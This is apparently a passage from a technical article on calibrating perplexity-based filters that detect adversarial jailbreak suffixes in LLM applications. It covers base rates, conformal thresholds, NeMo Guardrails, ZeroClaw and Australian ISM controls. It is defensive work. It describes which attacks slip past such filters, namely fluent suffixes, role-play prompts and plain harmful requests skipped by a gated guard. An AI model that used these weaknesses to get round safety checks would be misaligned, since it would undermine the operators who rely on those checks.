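Alshaalan and Rodrigues used a stream of 724 adversarial and 16,573 benign prompts in one experiment in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*. On this stream, a filter that detects 80% of adversarial prompts and flags 10% of benign ones would raise about 579 correct alarms and 1,657 false ones, a precision of 26%. On a balanced set, its precision would be 89%.

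Now suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack and the false positive rate is only 0.1%. In a million prompts, the filter would catch 80 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag about 1,000 ordinary prompts, so its precision would be about 7%. To reach 50%, it could wrongly flag only one ordinary prompt in 12,500. That rate is also hard to verify, because an operator would need to see no false alarms in about 37,500 ordinary prompts to be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

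The true share of attacks is uncertain. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose 4.2% for their stream because studies of real chat logs put toxic and unsafe inputs at 3% to 10%. But those inputs presumably include many harmful requests in plain language, while all 724 attacks in the stream have optimised suffixes, so suffix attacks probably make up much less than 4.2% of inputs on most services.

Counting alarms per user can help, since automated attacks usually take many attempts. Suppose a filter has a false positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 80%, and the operator investigates anyone with at least five alarms. If errors are independent, the operator would investigate about 0.015% of ordinary users who send 50 messages each, and 99% of attackers who make ten attempts. In practice errors cluster by user, so a programmer who pastes code into every message could easily trigger five false alarms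 in a morning.

### Choosing the threshold with the best F1

Researchers often pick the threshold with the highest F1 on labelled data. This assumes that the labelled attacks resemble future ones, and that attacks are as common in the data as they will be in real traffic. The second assumption is usually badly wrong. The table gives an invented detector's F1 at four thresholds, for three shares of attacks.

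| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | F1, half attacks | F1, 4.2% attacks | F1, one attack in 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 95% | 20% | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.001 |
| Medium | 80% | 5% | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| High | 60% | 0.5% | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.023 |
| Very high | 40% | 0.05% | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.125 |

The low threshold performs best on balanced data. But when only one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, it would raise about 2,100 false alarms for every correct alarm, and the very high threshold has the best F1.

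The same thing happened with real detectors. On the balanced benchmark of Alshaalan and Rodrigues, whole-prompt perplexity had a best F1 of 0.67 on all six models, which is what a filter gets by flagging every prompt. In a supplementary experiment, they chose benign prompts with about three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks. The threshold that maximised F1 for 15-token windows then caught every attack but also flagged 99% of the benign prompts. Maximising F1 can therefore select a threshold that no operator could use.

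An operator can reuse a balanced dataset by weighting the benign prompts to match the expected traffic, but weighting doesn't add data. With 1,012 benign prompts, a single false alarm is a rate of about 0.1%, so the test can't distinguish between the very low false-alarm rates that matter when attacks are rare.

### Choosing a threshold from ordinary traffic

The other common methods don't need labelled attacks. The simplest sets the threshold at a quantile of recent scores, such as the score that only 1% of prompts exceed. This keeps the workload predictable, so a service with 50,000 prompts a day would send 500 to its reviewers. The method also assumes that the traffic contains hardly any attacks. If 4.2% of prompts are attacks, a filter that flags 1% of prompts can catch at most 24% of them. If there are no attacks, the filter still raises 500 false alarms a day.

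The operator can instead set the false positive rate by applying the same calculation to prompts that someone has checked and found ordinary. Checking is slow, and the threshold depends on the few highest scores. With 1,000 prompts and a target of 1%, only ten lie above the threshold, and one user who pasted in a log file could account for several of them.

Conformal calibration chooses nearly the same threshold but adds a guarantee. The operator scores $n$ ordinary prompts, decides on a tolerable false positive rate $\alpha$, and sets the threshold at the $k$-th lowest score, where

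$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. If a new ordinary prompt comes from the same source as the $n$ prompts, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ possible ranks, leaving ties aside. The probability that it exceeds the threshold is therefore

$$\frac{n+1-k}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

With 999 prompts and an $\alpha$ of 1%, $k$ is 990, so a new ordinary prompt triggers an alarm only if it ranks among the top 10 of 1,000. This holds for any scoring method. A poor one detects fewer adversarial prompts but doesn't raise the false positive rate.

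The guarantee holds on average over all the samples the operator might have drawn. For any one sample of 999 prompts, the actual rate would usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. A target as strict as an $\alpha$ of 0.1% requires at least 999 prompts. With exactly 999, the threshold is the highest score in the sample. With fewer, $k$ is larger than $n$ and the method flags nothing.

The guarantee fails if the new prompts come from a different source. The highest score in AdvBench, which Jain and colleagues used as their threshold, is the conformal threshold for an $\alpha$ of $1/(n+1)$. With several hundred requests in AdvBench, the guaranteed false positive rate would be well under 1%, but their plain filter flagged 6.3% of normal instructions.

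An operator can also report a conformal p-value for each prompt, which is $(k+1)/(n+1)$, where $k$ is the number of the $n$ calibration scores that are at least as high as the prompt's score. With 999 calibration prompts, the p-value is never below 0.001. Unlike the 10⁻²⁷ of Hu and colleagues, it is a real error rate as long as the traffic hasn't changed since calibration.

For most services, a conformal threshold based on their own recent prompts seems the best starting point. Labelled attacks are still useful for measuring how many attacks the filter catches at that threshold.

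### NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's library for adding safety checks to chat applications, includes two perplexity rules. Both use GPT-2 Large to compute perplexity, according to NVIDIA's documentation page *Jailbreak Protection*. Unlike the methods in the previous section, both rules have default thresholds based on the scores of attacks.

The first rule divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags the prompt if the result is above 89.79. Lower perplexity therefore makes a prompt more likely to be flagged, even though jailbreaks typically have higher perplexity, according to the page. A prompt with a length of 3,000 and a perplexity of 20 scores 150 and is flagged. A gibberish attack with a length of 200 and a perplexity of 2,000 scores 0.1 and passes. The rule mainly targets long, fluent jailbreaks, such as role-play prompts.

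NVIDIA took prompts from AdvBench, ToxicChat and JailbreakChat, and added 1,000 harmless examples from the instruction collection Dolly-15k. The scores were as follows.

| Length divided by perplexity | Jailbreaks | Other prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| 25th percentile | 12.90 | 0.46 |
| Median | 47.32 | 2.40 |
| 75th percentile | 116.94 | 18.78 |
| Mean | 89.79 | 27.11 |
| Highest | 1,380.55 | 3,418.62 |

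The default threshold is the mean score of the jailbreaks, which is an odd choice because a few very high scores pull it well above the median. At this threshold, the rule detects 31.19% of the jailbreaks and flags 7.44% of the other prompts. If 4.2% of prompts were jailbreaks, about 15% of its alarms would be correct. A threshold of 18.78 would detect between half and three quarters of the jailbreaks but also flag a quarter of the other prompts.

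NVIDIA inspected the false positives and found that some were mislabeled jailbreaks and a substantial number resembled system prompts. The page describes the rule as generally safe for simple question answering and for applications that retrieve documents. In retrieval applications, the user's question probably has to be scored separately, because attaching a long, well-written document would raise the score considerably.

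The second rule is meant to catch gibberish and applies only to prompts of more than 20 words. It computes the perplexity of the beginning and the end of a prompt separately, and flags the prompt if either exceeds 1,845.65. This threshold is the second-lowest perplexity among 50 prompts that NVIDIA generated with GCG, so it catches 49 of them by design. For new GCG prompts of the same kind, the expected miss rate is 2 in 51, or about 4%.

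This rule flagged only 0.04% of the non-jailbreak prompts, far fewer than the first rule did. But if one prompt in 10,000 were a GCG attack, there would still be about four false alarms for every correct one. We also can't infer much from this result about fluent suffixes, because the threshold comes entirely from GCG prompts.

The operator also needs to plan for outages. If the detector crashes or takes too long to respond, the library lets the prompt through, logs the failure and returns no error, so the application appears to work normally without a filter. Speed may also be a problem. In NVIDIA's tests on ten prompts of between 5 and 2,048 tokens, the check took about 2.1 seconds on an ordinary processor and 0.1 seconds on a graphics processor. The detector ran as a separate local service in these tests, and NVIDIA recommends a separate service for production.

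### ZeroClaw's character-class filter

ZeroClaw, software that passes messages from chat channels to a language model, has a much simpler filter. ZeroClaw's *Perplexity Filter (Opt-In)*, a document from February 2026, describes three checks on the end of a message. The first computes a bigram perplexity over character classes, such as letters, digits and punctuation. The second measures the share of punctuation, and the third looks for strings that mix letters, digits and punctuation, as GCG suffixes often do.

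The filter needs no language model, and the project's tests require it to process a typical message in under 50 milliseconds. But the first check treats all letters alike. "Dog" and "xqz" both count as three letters in a row, so the check treats a suffix of randomly chosen words as normal.

The filter is off by default. ZeroClaw's *feat(security): add opt-in perplexity adversarial suffix filter*, the code change that introduced it, sets a default perplexity threshold of 18 and a window of 64 characters. A perplexity of 18 means the average transition between classes has a probability of about 1 in 18. The example in the separate document uses a perplexity threshold of 16.5, a window of 72 characters, a punctuation threshold of 25% and a minimum message length of 40 characters.

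Neither text gives a detection rate or a false positive rate. The advice is to raise the perplexity threshold if there are false positives, to raise the punctuation threshold if the filter blocks technical strings, and to leave the feature off unless it is specifically needed. The filter can block even harmless technical strings. For example, the fragment {"id": 4821, "ok": true} is 38% punctuation, so a message that ends in several such records would exceed the example punctuation threshold.

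### Australia's control ISM-1924

The Australian government's Information Security Manual once recommended that applications built on large language models evaluate the "sentence perplexity" of users' prompts to detect adversarial suffixes. The recommendation appears in the March 2025 edition as control ISM-1924 in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2025), and its wording dates from June 2024.

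The current control, in the September 2026 edition of the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2026), no longer mentions perplexity. It calls for generative AI applications to evaluate prompts for "adversarial inputs or suffixes" but doesn't specify a method. This wording dates from September 2025. That month's summary of changes (Australian Signals Directorate, 2025) mentions the wider range of applications and the new reference to unintended behaviour, but doesn't give a reason for removing perplexity.

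The change makes sense given the evidence that a perplexity filter largely misses fluent attacks and role-play. But the control sets no detection rate, false positive rate or test, so an application with a very weak filter could arguably comply.

The new edition has stricter rules for text that an AI agent retrieves from outside. Under control ISM-2158, such text remains untrusted even after the application has validated and sanitised it. A low anomaly score therefore doesn't justify letting an email change the agent's permissions.

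### Code, names and mixed languages

An overall false positive rate can hide large differences between kinds of text. Suppose 90% of a service's prompts are English prose, 8% are code and 2% mix two languages, with false positive rates of 0.5%, 5% and 20%. The overall rate of 1.25% may look acceptable, but almost a third of the false alarms come from the 2% of prompts that mix languages.

NVIDIA warns that both of its rules produce significantly more false positives on code and on languages other than English, but gives no figures. Alshaalan and Rodrigues come closer to measuring the problem in the supplementary experiment described above, where they varied the perplexity of the benign prompts and chose a new threshold each time. About half of these prompts were instructions in English, and the rest were questions in various languages.

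| Perplexity of benign prompts | False positives, CPD Online | False positives, 15-token windows |
|---|---:|---:|
| Similar to the attacks | 29% | 37% |
| About twice as high | 20% | 49% |
| About three times as high | 18% | 99% |

CPD Online, the detector that adds up entropy along a prompt, kept a detection rate of 83% to 84% throughout. The experiment doesn't show how either detector performs on a particular kind of text, because the rates combine all the languages and aren't reported separately for code, names, identifiers or spelling errors.

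An operator can measure these rates by sorting ordinary prompts into groups and counting the alarms in each. Conformal calibration can also be run separately for each group, so code can have its own threshold. Each group then needs its own sample, with at least 99 prompts for an $\alpha$ of 1%. Names and misspellings are harder to separate because they occur inside otherwise normal messages. An operator can test their effect by inserting a rare surname, an order number or a typo into prompts that pass and counting how many the filter then flags.

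### CPD Online as a gate for LLaMA Guard

A filter with many false positives can still save money if a flag only triggers a second check. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this with LLaMA Guard, a language model that Meta trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe. The model took about half a second per prompt on a fast graphics processor. CPD Online scored every prompt in the stream of 17,297, and LLaMA Guard checked only those that scored above a threshold. The system treated the rest as benign.

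| Guard and gate | Precision | Detection rate | F1 | Guard calls saved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA Guard 1, no gate | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0% |
| LLaMA Guard 1, 5-token windows | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 18.2% |
| LLaMA Guard 1, CPD Online | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 42.2% |
| LLaMA Guard 2, no gate | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0% |
| LLaMA Guard 2, 10-token windows | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 13.5% |
| LLaMA Guard 2, CPD Online | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 33.8% |

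With LLaMA Guard 1, CPD Online saved 7,301 calls, or about 67 minutes of the 2.6-hour total. Whole-prompt perplexity saved only eight calls, but this comparison favours CPD Online because the benign prompts were again chosen to have about three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks.

The savings depend heavily on how one picks the threshold. The 42.2% and 33.8% savings are the largest among all settings whose F1 rounds to the best two-digit value. CPD Online saved 22.3% and 16.7% at the settings with the highest unrounded F1, and the paper's abstract reports these lower figures.

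F1 can stay the same or rise even when more attacks get through. With LLaMA Guard 1, the gate let through roughly 20 more attacks but avoided roughly 45 false alarms, and F1 rose slightly. An operator who cares mostly about missed attacks might not accept that tradeoff.

The gate had to flag many benign prompts to miss so few attacks. It flagged and forwarded 9,996 prompts, at least 9,272 of them benign, which is at least 56% of all the benign prompts. That rate would be far too high for a filter that refuses whatever it flags, but here a false alarm adds half a second of computing time.

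The table doesn't show a more serious loss, which is in catching harmful requests written in ordinary language. LLaMA Guard can recognise these too, but every attack in the stream has a suffix. Alshaalan and Rodrigues observed that plain requests have similar entropies whether they are harmful or not. The gate would therefore probably let harmful plain requests bypass the guard about as often as benign ones, which was 44% of the time in this experiment. If the guard alone would catch 90 out of 100 such requests, it would catch about 50 behind the gate. The main model might still refuse the other 40, but the operator installed the guard to catch requests that the main model doesn't refuse.

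The exact figure could differ, because short, clear harmful requests may score lower than the unusual benign prompts in this stream. An operator can measure the loss by sending a random 5% of the skipped prompts to the guard. In this experiment, that would have added about 365 calls and reduced the savings from 42.2% to 40.1%. It is safer to run the guard on every prompt and use the anomaly score only to add checks, but this saves no guard calls.

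### Recalibrating when traffic changes

A threshold goes out of date when a service adds a coding feature, opens in a new country or changes the model that computes the scores. The default of 1,845.65 in NeMo Guardrails, for example, applies to GPT-2 Large and would mean something different with another model. CPD Online takes its baseline from the system prompt, so the baseline adjusts when the developer edits that prompt, but the alarm threshold stays the same. Alshaalan and Rodrigues name a strong shift in benign prompts as a limitation and recommend regular recalibration. They chose a new threshold for each level of perplexity in their experiments, so the results don't show how badly an old threshold would perform.

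The share of flagged prompts is a useful warning sign. When attacks are rare, it nearly equals the false positive rate. A service that normally flags 1% of 50,000 prompts a day would expect about 500 alarms, and if errors were independent, the count would rarely move outside 455 to 545. A day with 700 alarms means something has changed. The cause could be a popular new feature or a burst of attacks, so someone has to read a sample of the flagged prompts to find out.

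If the threshold is automatically reset to flag the top 1% of recent traffic and attacks grow to 3% of prompts, the threshold rises until the filter misses at least two thirds of the attacks. If the operator recalibrates only on prompts that passed, the threshold falls instead. Each round removes another 1% of the remaining ordinary traffic, so after ten rounds the filter flags 9.6% of all ordinary traffic. The calibration sample should therefore include flagged prompts that a reviewer has judged harmless.

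Privacy rules can make such a sample hard to keep. The Australian Signals Directorate now asks that applications securely delete all prompts and outputs when a chat session is removed. An operator could keep only each prompt's score, length and language, which is enough to recalculate a threshold. But if the scoring model changes, the old scores are useless, and the operator has to collect a new sample because there is no text to rescore.
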